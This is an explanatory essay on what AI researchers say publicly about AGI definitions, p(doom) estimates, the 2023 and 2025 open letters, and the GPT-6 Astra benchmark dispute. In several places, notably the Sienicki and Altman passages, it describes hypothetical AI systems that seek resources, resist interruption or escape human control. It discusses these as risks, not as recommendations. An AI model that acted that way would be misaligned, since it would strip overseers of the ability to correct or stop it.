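# What AI researchers say in public about general intelligence, extinction risk and how language models work, and what this shows about their attitudes

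## The terms, the speakers and what a statement can show

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers disagree in public, often bluntly, about their field. Some say they are trying to build machines as capable as people, some say such machines might kill everyone, and many admit that nobody fully understands the language models that companies already sell. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who estimates a 99% chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe, with Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award for his work on neural networks and thinks the chance is effectively zero. To interpret such claims, an outsider needs to know what the words mean, who is speaking, and how far one person's remark represents the profession.

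### Language models and what might follow them

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of text. A neural network is a program made of layers of many simple units, joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples, and whenever it predicts badly, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that it predicts slightly better next time. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

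The result can continue a text but is not yet much of an assistant. Developers turn it into one through post-training, in which they train the model further on chosen examples and then reward the outputs that human raters prefer. In mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, they reward correct results directly. Many recent models also write out intermediate steps before they answer. Companies connect some models to web browsers, memory and other tools so that the models can pursue a task over many steps, and people call these systems agents.

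A network's weights come from training, and no programmer writes down the rules it follows. Working out what computations the weights perform is a separate research field called interpretability.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for the larger goal. Bengio and colleagues define it as a hypothetical system that "equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks". Other speakers set the bar higher or lower, and *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* notes that answers in earlier surveys varied with the definition of AGI. Some surveys ask instead about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. That is a stricter test because it includes physical tasks such as plumbing as well as cognitive ones.

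Superintelligence means a machine that greatly exceeds the best people in nearly every field. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) quotes Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, telling the news site Axios in an interview that models are "getting superhuman in many of their capabilities". This is easily mistaken for a claim about superintelligence, but it is weaker, because a machine can be superhuman at some tasks, as a chess program is at chess, without exceeding people in nearly every field.

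Many arguments that AGI would lead to superintelligence rely on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, with less and less human work. This can range from a programmer letting a model write some test code to a laboratory running without people, so two observers can look at the same company and disagree about whether the process has begun.

Most of the companies discussed here are frontier labs, the firms that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. All of them employ people to work on alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend. Bengio and colleagues add that the intentions may also be those of users or of society as a whole, and that these can conflict. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that catastrophic risk requires neither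 consciousness nor hostility in the machine. A system with a badly specified goal might seek resources or resist interruption because doing so helps it finish its task, though the paper adds that this does not follow for every capable system.

### What counts as doom

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power over the future. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) call a disaster "catastrophic" if it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population or more but allows eventual recovery, and "existential" if humanity could never regain its full potential.

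Sienicki and Sienicki divide existential catastrophes into human extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which people permanently lose any meaningful influence over where civilisation goes. Under this division, an event that killed billions would not be extinction if some people survived, and it might not be existential at all if the survivors could rebuild. A healthy, prosperous population that had handed every important decision to machines, and could never take them back, would have suffered an existential catastrophe even if nobody had died. Sienicki and Sienicki note that the philosopher Nick Bostrom already counted the drastic and permanent curtailment of humanity's potential as existential in 2002.

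A person's p(doom) is the probability they give to AI causing an existential catastrophe. People often state it without giving a date or defining "doom". Scribner observes that some speakers mean literal extinction, while others include collapse or loss of control.

An invented researcher shows how much this can matter. She thinks there is a 20% chance that someone builds superintelligence by 2040, and a one-in-three chance that someone does so by 2100. If it happens, she gives a 10% chance that everyone dies and a further 20% chance that people survive but lose control of their future permanently. To keep the sums simple, suppose she also thinks that AI brings doom only through superintelligence, and soon after its arrival or never. Then for any deadline T:

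P(doom by T) = P(superintelligence by T) × P(doom, given superintelligence)

Depending on the question, her answers are:

| | Extinction only | Extinction or permanent disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| By 2040 | 2% | 6% |
| By 2100 | about 3% | 10% |
| If someone builds superintelligence | 10% | 30% |

She can tell one interviewer 2%, another 10% and a third 30% without changing her mind about anything. A reader who saw the three figures in three newspapers might conclude she was growing more frightened. The differences between her figures come mostly from the choices about disempowerment and the condition, and least from the deadline. The deadline would matter far more for someone who expected superintelligence in the 2060s.

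The table leaves out other ambiguities. "Doom" may include a terrorist using an AI system to design a pathogen, or only a system that escapes control. The figure may or may not allow for efforts to prevent the disaster. It may reflect the speaker's own reading of the arguments, or a view the speaker has softened after noticing that clever colleagues disagree. Each of these choices can change the number a lot, and interviewers rarely ask about any of them.

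This makes it hard to average estimates from different people. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that figures with different conditions, time horizons or endpoints cannot be combined directly. A reader also can't simply add one person's figures for extinction, collapse and disempowerment, because these outcomes may overlap. The invented researcher's 10% and 20% can be added only because the second figure excludes the cases where everyone dies. Published forecasts are hard to compare for the same reason. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) reports that two groups in a forecasting tournament gave average estimates of 3% and 0.38% for AI-caused extinction by 2100. It also reports "a real chance of a catastrophe" over the next 1,000 years. The longer deadline surely explains part of the difference, but the outcome has also changed from extinction to catastrophe.

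The exact digits in these estimates also carry little information. Scribner gives Yampolskiy's estimate as 99.99%, while *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* gives it as 99%. The figures look similar, but the second leaves a chance of avoiding doom a hundred times larger than the first. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks and a Nobel laureate, gave 10% to 20% on CNN in August 2026 and said of people who offer such estimates, "They're just giving you their gut feeling."

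### Who speaks, and in what form

Newspapers tend to call anyone who gives a p(doom) an expert. Scribner's collection of estimates lists Hinton and LeCun alongside Elon Musk (around 20%) and Dario Amodei (10% to 25%). Musk has founded and financed AI companies but is not known as a researcher. Amodei did research before he became chief executive of Anthropic.

An academic researcher usually has the most freedom to speak, but often has no access to unreleased models. A researcher inside a frontier lab may have seen those models, but also has a salary from the lab, probably shares in it, and very likely a duty of confidentiality. A company head who used to be a researcher can follow the technical arguments, but speaks for an organisation that needs investors, customers and the goodwill of governments. Critics from nearby fields such as linguistics, cognitive science and philosophy may have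 thought more carefully than engineers about what "understanding" means, but know less about what a particular model can currently do.

Speakers also change jobs. LeCun was the chief AI scientist at Meta and has since founded his own company, AMI Labs, so his commercial interests in 2026 differ from those he had at Meta. Readers can't tell which interests he had when he made a remark unless the quotation is dated.

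The form of a statement matters nearly as much as the speaker. Someone who signs a letter usually didn't choose its words and may have had private reasons for accepting them. The one-sentence statement on extinction risk of 2023 gave no probability. An essay is the best place to look for reasoning because its author has had time to define terms and attach conditions, though the head of a company may have had a lot of help with the drafting.

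In an interview, the interviewer frames the discussion, and people say things they would not write, so their answers are less rehearsed but also less exact. A social media post is shorter and is often a reply to another post, which readers may not see when someone else quotes the reply. Witnesses before a legislature prepare their testimony and may face penalties for lying, but they often want the legislators to do something. Anonymous survey respondents do not risk their reputations, but the organisers choose the wording of the question, and a respondent may have spent thirty seconds on it.

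### From a sentence to a field's attitude

Suppose a newspaper quotes a researcher as saying that AI will probably kill everyone. A reader who concludes that AI researchers in general think so is assuming that the researcher said it, meant it literally, believes it, and is typical of the field.

News reports can misstate what a researcher said without inventing a quotation. In 2023 Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said on the podcast *Bankless* that there was a 10% to 20% chance of AI systems taking over and leaving a large share of humanity dead. He also spoke of perhaps a 50/50 chance of doom shortly after human-level systems arrive. The headline of TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?* put his estimate of doom at 50% but left out the reference to human-level systems. Al-Sibai's *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There’s a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse* gave only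 the top of the 10% to 20% range. Neither headline distinguishes the death of many or most people from the death of everyone.

The second step fails when speakers joke, exaggerate or use shorthand. A researcher who jokes over a drink that "we're all going to die" has not made a forecast, and a speaker who says 10% may mean only that the danger is too large to ignore. Shorthand is harder to recognise. Engineers say that a model "wants" or "knows" something because explaining its behaviour in terms of weights would take a paragraph. Sienicki and Sienicki allow that descriptions in terms of desire or fear may be convenient, but they think such language obscures the causes of a system's behaviour. When an expert says that a model understands a question, it takes some work to tell whether the expert was making a considered claim about minds or only meant that the answer was right.

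It is harder to check whether speakers believe a statement than to check what they said. A company head might exaggerate a danger to make the product sound powerful, or play it down to avoid putting off customers. Academics have grants and reputations to protect, and a researcher under contract may stay quiet about the most relevant facts. But an incentive to say something does not show that the speaker disbelieves it, since people often take jobs that suit opinions they already held. A personal sacrifice, such as giving up a well-paid post, is better evidence of belief than another interview, but it does not show that the belief is correct, because sincere experts have been wrong before.

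The last step fails because of a selection effect, a distortion that arises when the people we hear from differ from those we don't. Reporters look for striking views and don't call researchers who find the question dull. People who worry about AI are more likely to make a career of studying its dangers, and then to appear in the news as specialists. The choice of who counts as an expert can also determine the result. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 domain experts and generalist forecasters who disagreed about the danger. The concerned side, all of them domain experts, put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics, mostly forecasters with strong track records, put it at 0.12%. This is a sensible way to study a disagreement, but an average of the two camps would mainly reflect how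 many people the organisers had recruited to each.

A reader who is 90% sure of each of the four steps, given the ones before it, should be only about 66% sure of the conclusion. But a statement that fails at one step may still be good evidence of something else. If a chief executive issues a warning without believing it, the warning still shows what the company thinks is useful to say, and an unrepresentative researcher may have seen something that the majority has not. Anonymous surveys avoid misquotation and reach people whom no reporter would call. But they are reliable only if respondents read the question literally and have a settled belief to report, and if the people who ignored the invitation are much like those who replied.

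## How researchers describe the goal of general intelligence

Scientists worried about losing control of thinking machines before any existed. In a 1951 talk, Alan Turing, the mathematician whose theoretical work underlies the modern computer, argued that machines able to learn would soon outstrip human powers, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker, gave a fuller argument in 1965, imagining an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones, a process now called recursive self-improvement. Good called it "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

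Also in 1965, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but by 1985 they still couldn't. Simon defined the goal by the work machines could do, while Good defined it by their intellect. Today's companies still choose between these two definitions.

Other computer scientists shared Turing and Good's concern. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) cites a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists that the AI researcher Donald Michie reported in 1973. Of those who answered a question about machines eventually taking over human affairs, about half called the risk negligible and most of the others called it substantial. The poll is weak evidence because Michie gave almost no details, but it shows that the fear existed decades before the companies that now sell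 chatbots.

The term AGI came into wide use much later. When Müller and Bostrom ran their survey in 2012 and 2013, only a small minority of researchers pursued general AI directly and used that label. They avoided the term because it would have associated their questionnaire with one camp. Instead, they asked about high-level machine intelligence, which they defined as a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". This is far looser than the later survey definition, which covers every task. Even so, one expert replied that they could not say what a typical human was.

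### OpenAI and Sam Altman

Altman was running Y Combinator, a start-up investment firm, when he published two blog posts about AI in early 2015, some months before he helped found OpenAI. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more certain to come, but less likely to kill everyone. Like Sienicki and Sienicki a decade later, he thought a machine could wipe people out without being hostile, while taking resources for some other goal. He compared this to the way we wash our hands without any ill will towards the bacteria.

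In *Machine intelligence, part 2*, Altman asked governments to regulate the work. He suggested that, beyond a certain point, they could require developers to use only computers cut off from networks and to have a person approve each round of self-improvement. He agreed that such a machine might solve many of humanity's serious problems, but wrote that this was "not the default case". He also thanked Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, for reading drafts. According to Galef (2015), in *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'*, Altman told a conference audience in June 2015 that "AI will probably most likely lead to the end of the world", and that there would be great companies in the meantime. The line sounds like a joke, and the blog posts are much better evidence of what he thought because he argued the point there at length.

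OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, and The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) reported on it that month. The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is based on performance at paid work, and doesn't require the systems to understand anything or to learn the way people do. OpenAI hoped that AGI would benefit everyone. It wanted to avoid harm to humanity, undue concentration of power, and a race late in AGI's development that left no time for safety precautions. If a careful rival came close to AGI first, OpenAI promised to stop competing and help, typically once the rival had a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

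This definition is hard to check because "most" could refer to the number of jobs, the hours worked or the wages paid. The value of work also changes when machines can do it. If a model translated every document in the world for almost nothing, translation would lose most of its economic value, and the same skill would count for less under the definition.

In OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), Altman defined AGI differently, as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". He expected it to bring abundance, faster economic growth and new scientific knowledge. He also listed misuse, drastic accidents and social disruption as risks, and wrote that a misaligned superintelligent AGI, or an autocratic regime with a decisive lead in superintelligence, could do the world grievous harm. He said OpenAI would act "as if these risks are existential", but that stopping development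 forever was neither possible nor desirable. These dangers are about as grave as those he described in 2015, when he said that a good outcome was not the default. But in 2023, when he was running the company with the most to lose from a halt, he wrote of "boundless downside and boundless upside" and did not call either the default.

Since then he has moved away from the word. In July 2024, Fortune (2024) described an internal OpenAI scale of progress towards AGI with five levels:

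1. conversational chatbots
2. human-level problem solving
3. agents that can take actions
4. systems that aid invention
5. AI that can do the work of a whole organisation

At a conference in 2025, Altman said that the question of what AGI is mostly "doesn't matter" and that the same person often defines it in different ways, according to AI Magazine (2025). His own definitions have varied too. When CNBC asked him that August whether the new GPT-5 brought AGI closer, he replied that AGI was "not a super useful term" because companies and individuals use it in different senses, Newsio (2025) reported. He still had a standard in mind, and GPT-5 fell short of it because it could not keep learning after training, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's Sam Altman*.

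Altman has also suggested that AGI may already have "whooshed by" with surprisingly little effect on society, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"*. In July 2026 he went further and said on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity", as Fortune (2026) reported. The singularity usually means the point at which self-improving technology changes the world faster than people can foresee. OpenAI's 2026 statement *Built for Broad Benefit* still gives the company's mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), though, the principles that Altman published that year put less emphasis on AGI than the company's Charter did.

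### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

In 2007, years before most of the industry had a definition, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter wrote that intelligence measures an agent's ability to "achieve goals in a wide range of environments". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) quotes this line in its survey of rival definitions. Legg and Hutter called their concept universal intelligence. Their definition doesn't mention people, and they considered human intelligence far too limited to serve as the standard.

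In a 2011 written interview for the web forum LessWrong, Legg gave even odds of human-level AI by 2028. Asked how likely human extinction was within a year of its arrival, he said he didn't know, maybe 5%, maybe 50%, and that he didn't think anyone had a good estimate. Such a wide range is probably more honest than a single figure. In December 2025 he said that "minimal AGI", meaning agents able to handle many human cognitive tasks, could arrive as early as 2028, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. It is hard to tell how far his old forecast has held up and how far the target has become easier.

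Legg also co-wrote *Levels of AGI* (2023) with other Google DeepMind researchers. The paper rates systems separately on breadth and performance, and sets the performance levels by comparison with skilled adults. A "competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile, an "expert" system the 90th and a "virtuoso" the 99th, while a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The paper puts the general chatbots of 2023 at the lowest level of AGI, "emerging", and does not require physical skills. It ties risks to how much autonomy people give a system, and lists misalignment and concentration of power as risks of fully autonomous systems. People who disagree about whether a system "is AGI" can use the scale to say which level they mean.

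Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, describes AGI as a system able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do", a definition Goldfeder and colleagues also quote. This standard is demanding, because lacking even one ordinary mental skill could count against a system. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he said that current systems were "nowhere near" AGI, Fortune (2026) reported. On *60 Minutes* in 2025, he said that AI might help to end disease, perhaps within a decade or so. He also worried that people might use AI for harm, or lose control of systems as they act more independently.

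Amodei dislikes the term AGI and prefers "powerful AI". Fortune (2025) paraphrased him as saying that it could arrive by 2027 and bring a new age of health and abundance, if it doesn't kill everyone. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* defines powerful AI as a system that is smarter than a Nobel laureate across most relevant fields, works alone for days or weeks on tasks it can do through a computer, and can run as millions of copies. He thought it might compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten, though he also gives a substantial p(doom).

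Hassabis and Amodei set different standards, and a machine could meet either one without meeting the other. It could make Nobel-worthy discoveries in several sciences and still fail Hassabis's test because it couldn't follow the plot of a film. A machine that matched an average office worker at every mental task would come close to passing Hassabis's test but fall far short of the Nobel laureate in Amodei's standard. So when Amodei expects powerful AI within a couple of years and Hassabis sees nothing close to AGI, they differ partly because they are talking about different goals.

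### Whether human intelligence is general

LeCun denies that human intelligence is general, which every definition that takes people as the standard assumes. In a talk in Paris in February 2025, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he said his group at Meta avoided the term "AGI" because human intelligence is quite specialised. They used "advanced machine intelligence", or AMI, which they pronounced like the French word for friend.

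He was blunter that December on the podcast *The Information Bottleneck*, where he called the concept of general intelligence "complete BS". He argued that people have the illusion of being general because they can't see the problems they are unable to handle. He gave chess as an example, saying "we suck" at it because the human brain lacks the memory to search through many possible sequences of moves the way computers do.

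Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence, according to The Decoder, which quotes both men. Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree. But he said that brains and the large models that AI companies train are approximate Turing machines, so in principle they could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that can carry out any computation given enough time and memory. On chess, he found it amazing that a brain that evolved for hunting and gathering could have invented the game, along with science and the 747.

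LeCun answered at more length in a February 2026 paper with Goldfeder and two other co-authors. They doubt that brains are approximate Turing machines, but argue that it would not matter if they were, because a person with finite memory, time and attention can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. They also cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which says roughly that no learning method beats the others when averaged over every possible problem. A method does well when it suits the particular problems it is used on. They argue that even Magnus Carlsen, often considered the best chess player in history, is good only by human standards, since an ordinary computer can beat him.

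Hassabis's argument proves less than it seems to, because a cheap laptop with unlimited memory could also compute anything computable, and nobody would call it intelligent for that reason. The relevant measure is how much a system can learn with the resources it actually has, which he and LeCun agree is limited. But LeCun's argument counts all possible problems, and almost all of these are meaningless jumbles that nobody will ever need to solve. Failing at them hardly makes people narrow in the ordinary sense. Much of the disagreement is about whether "general" should mean "good at everything" or "able to learn a very wide range of useful things".

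LeCun's objection to the word "general" also leaves open the possibility that machines will surpass people. Goldfeder and colleagues propose the goal of "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which could learn to exceed people at anything important that people do and could also fill gaps in what people can do. Such a machine would be far more capable than one that matched an educated adult. LeCun doubts that language models will lead there, but that is a separate claim.

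Their survey also helps distinguish definitions that require a machine to already do tasks from those that require it to be able to learn them. It shows how easily these definitions are confused, too. One of its tables lists the sentence from OpenAI's Charter twice, with a different criticism each time, and one of the entries wrongly attributes the sentence to *Levels of AGI*.

### A definition with a score

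Most of these definitions don't include a test. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to supply one in *A Definition of AGI*. Their co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of claims about language models. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They leave out physical skills, and they also leave out economic value because they consider earning money poor evidence of general intelligence, since a narrow product like the iPhone can earn billions. They mention reports that OpenAI and Microsoft had considered treating AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit.

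Hendrycks and colleagues based their method on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which psychologists built from about a century of research on test results. The theory divides intelligence into broad abilities and many narrower ones. Hendrycks and colleagues took ten broad abilities, gave each ten points, and specified tasks for each. Many of the tasks are easy for people, such as recalling the main conflict in a film from the previous weekend or counting the people in a picture. A system that passes every task scores 100%, which the researchers equate with AGI.

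| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

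The total score doubled in about two years, but both models scored zero on storing new memories. The paper warns that developers can hide this weakness by giving a model a huge working memory, so that it rereads a whole project each time it answers. It calls such workarounds "capability contortions" and predicts that they will fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context.

The total depends heavily on how one combines the ten abilities. Simple addition lets strength in mathematics make up for amnesia. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) treats general intelligence as adequate ability across all the domains, and combines the scores with an adjustable exponent, p. If each ability has a score s between 0 and 1, then:

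AGI score = (average of sᵖ)^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the ordinary average, and GPT-5 gets 57%. Lower values of p penalise weak spots more. At p = 0.5 the same ten scores in the table give GPT-5 about 49%, and as p approaches zero its score falls to zero, because it scores zero on one ability. The choice of p depends on how far one thinks a strength can compensate for a missing ability, and no experiment can settle that.

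Hendrycks and colleagues admit that equal weights are one choice among many, that their examples suit English speakers, and that different graders could reach different totals. They recommend publishing the whole profile with the score. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which proposes a way to judge claims that AGI has arrived, also points out that the definition leaves unclear whether performing when prompted is enough, since an educated adult can also decide what needs doing.

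### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At the press briefing, its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he closed with the words quoted in its headline. His other remarks were much less definite. Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* cites an account of the same briefing in which Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable to feel" that the AGI era had begun.

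Brockman's evidence included Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games from the ARC Prize Foundation. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and goal of each game. People can solve all of the games. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the model's score as 99.9%.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's best scores with two different "harnesses", the software that passes each game to the model and sends back its moves. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, which is used to compare models from different companies. In that set-up, the model carried forward only the notes it selected. It scored 99.9% with a harness that used features OpenAI had designed for its own models, which preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long conversations. The 37-point difference comes mainly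 from how the software handled the model's memory.

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra does remarkably well on part of this definition. With the OpenAI features, at its highest reasoning setting, it needed fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels. It looks less efficient when measured by cost, since the run that scored 99.9% cost about $18,800, which would have paid for nearly 1,500 human attempts at ARC Prize's rate of $12.78 a game, before bonuses. ARC Prize also thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, and Astra did not solve all of them that way. The larger problem is that the definition covers any skill, while the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. ARC Prize had said in advance that a near-perfect score would not prove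 AGI. It called the result a major milestone and declined to call Astra AGI.

The Charter's definition requires different evidence, little of which comes from games. Axios reports that Astra formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game in OpenAI's demonstrations, and the company says it can also draft a tax return and lay out a circuit board. These are tasks within jobs, and nobody has shown from them that Astra outperforms people at most paid work. Physical jobs make the test harder. If, hypothetically, 30% of wages paid for work that needs a body and Astra could do none of it, Astra would have to outperform people at more than 71% of the remaining work, measured by wages, to reach half of the total. It would also have to do this with little supervision. That is possible in principle, but the launch evidence doesn't show it.

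Astra would probably fail the standard in *A Definition of AGI* because of its memory. Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-4 and GPT-5, so any total for Astra is a guess. If it earned every point except those for storing long-term memories, it would get 90%, and the paper describes a system with that profile as functionally impaired by amnesia. Neither of ARC Prize's set-ups tests whether Astra would remember next week what it learned today. Keeping notes and condensing a long conversation look like the workarounds the paper warns about. This verdict could change quickly if Astra turned out to store new memories reliably. The verdict under the Charter would still depend on what work Astra can do.

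Astra therefore has an impressive partial result under ARC Prize's definition, no proven result under the Charter's, and a likely fail on the psychologists' tests. People who accept every published measurement of Astra could still reach any of these conclusions, depending on the definition they use.

Marcus was denying a looser claim than Brockman's. On 6 September Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived". Marcus answered within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", and called the post an attempt to take over a scientific question "by corporate fiat". He was right about the missing definition. But *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the consultancy Forrester, also criticises Marcus. He had helped to write *A Definition of AGI*, and then moved the debate to ten requirements from a bet of his, several of which Forrester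 thinks describe something closer to superintelligence. Changing the test after a strong result opens Marcus to the same suspicion as Huang, who claimed success without naming a test.

OpenAI's other definition, "generally smarter than humans", would not have settled the matter. One expert interviewed by Information Age responded, "Which humans? Smarter at what?" The respondent who could not say what a typical human was had raised much the same problem more than a decade earlier.

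In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) conclude that differing definitions cause much of the apparent disagreement about when AGI will arrive. They also find that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about both the timing and the risk, so better definitions would remove only some of the disagreement. Language models largely drafted this RAND report, and researchers then checked and revised it.

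## The open letters of 2023 and 2025

Altman, Hassabis and Amodei define their goals differently, but on 30 May 2023 all three signed the same sentence about human extinction, published by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco. Two months earlier the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, had called for a pause in training the largest AI models, and in October 2025 it called for a ban on superintelligence. Well-known researchers signed all three texts, but their signatures don't show how widely the profession shares these views.

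| | Pause letter (March 2023) | Extinction statement (May 2023) | Superintelligence statement (October 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it says | Laboratories are racing to build systems that nobody can understand or reliably control | Reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority | Nobody should develop superintelligence under present conditions |
| What it asks for | At least six months without training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | No particular action | A ban until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it |
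| Signatures | About 32,000 | More than 350 at release | More than 700 at release, about 134,000 later |
| Well-known signers | Bengio, Stuart Russell, Musk, Steve Wozniak | Hinton, Bengio, Altman, Hassabis, Amodei | Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Wozniak, Steve Bannon, Prince Harry |
| Notable absences | Most people at the leading laboratories; LeCun | LeCun and Meta's leaders | No head of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind among the names the organisers announced |

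The signature totals are less informative than they look. The web page of the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) lists 31,810 signatures, but *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) reported more than 50,000 within two months. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reported that some signatures were false, including LeCun's and Chinese president Xi Jinping's. The institute then tightened its checks, which may explain some of the difference.

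AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700 signers when the superintelligence statement came out, and the Future of Life Institute has since listed 134,015. Anyone can sign these two texts online, so most signers are probably members of the public.

### The request for a pause

The pause letter of March 2023 called on every laboratory to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest, for at least six months. It said the pause should be public and verifiable, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, with independent audits. The letter also called for new regulators, legal liability for harm caused by AI, public money for safety research and watermarks to identify machine-made media. It quoted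 OpenAI's recent statement in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* that independent review before training might become important at some point, and said that this point had come.

"Pause Giant AI Experiments", the 2023 letter, made its case by asking whether people should let machines flood their information channels with propaganda, whether they should automate away every job, whether they should develop minds that might replace them, and whether they should risk losing control of civilisation. It gave no forecast, and the word "extinction" does not appear in its body.

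According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), its staff wrote the letter in consultation with experts such as Bengio and the Berkeley computer scientist Russell, and with the heads of several nonprofits. The other signatories first saw it when the institute asked them to sign.

The sharpest criticism came from researchers whose work the letter cited. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about the harms of large language models, which the letter cited first as evidence that AI poses profound risks. In a response that the DAIR Institute (2023) published on 31 March, they agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarking, but called the rest of the letter "fearmongering and AI hype".

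They objected that talk of "powerful digital minds" makes software sound like an agent, so that people blame the machine for harms instead of the company that built it. They traced the letter's focus on such minds to longtermism, the view that improving the very distant future is a leading moral priority. The letter, they wrote, addressed none of the harms already happening, such as exploited workers, stolen data, a flood of synthetic media, and power in the hands of a few people. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and model designs and to take responsibility for what their products produce.

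In an FAQ published the same day, the institute responded to the general complaint. It called discrimination, misinformation, damage to workers, concentrated economic power and several other present harms deeply concerning, and said that present and future dangers "are not mutually exclusive challenges". It also pointed to its support for the European Union's AI Act and for arms control on autonomous weapons. In response to the charge of hype, it acknowledged that its belief in AGI might be wrong, but said the consequences would be profound if the belief was right.

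The four critics overstated their case in one respect. The letter mentions propaganda and says that "unelected tech leaders" must not make such decisions alone. But it doesn't mention exploited workers or stolen data, and according to the FAQ, the pause would not have affected products already on the market. Even if every laboratory had paused for six months, the harms the critics listed would have continued unless the regulators and liability rules that the letter also requested had arrived in the meantime.

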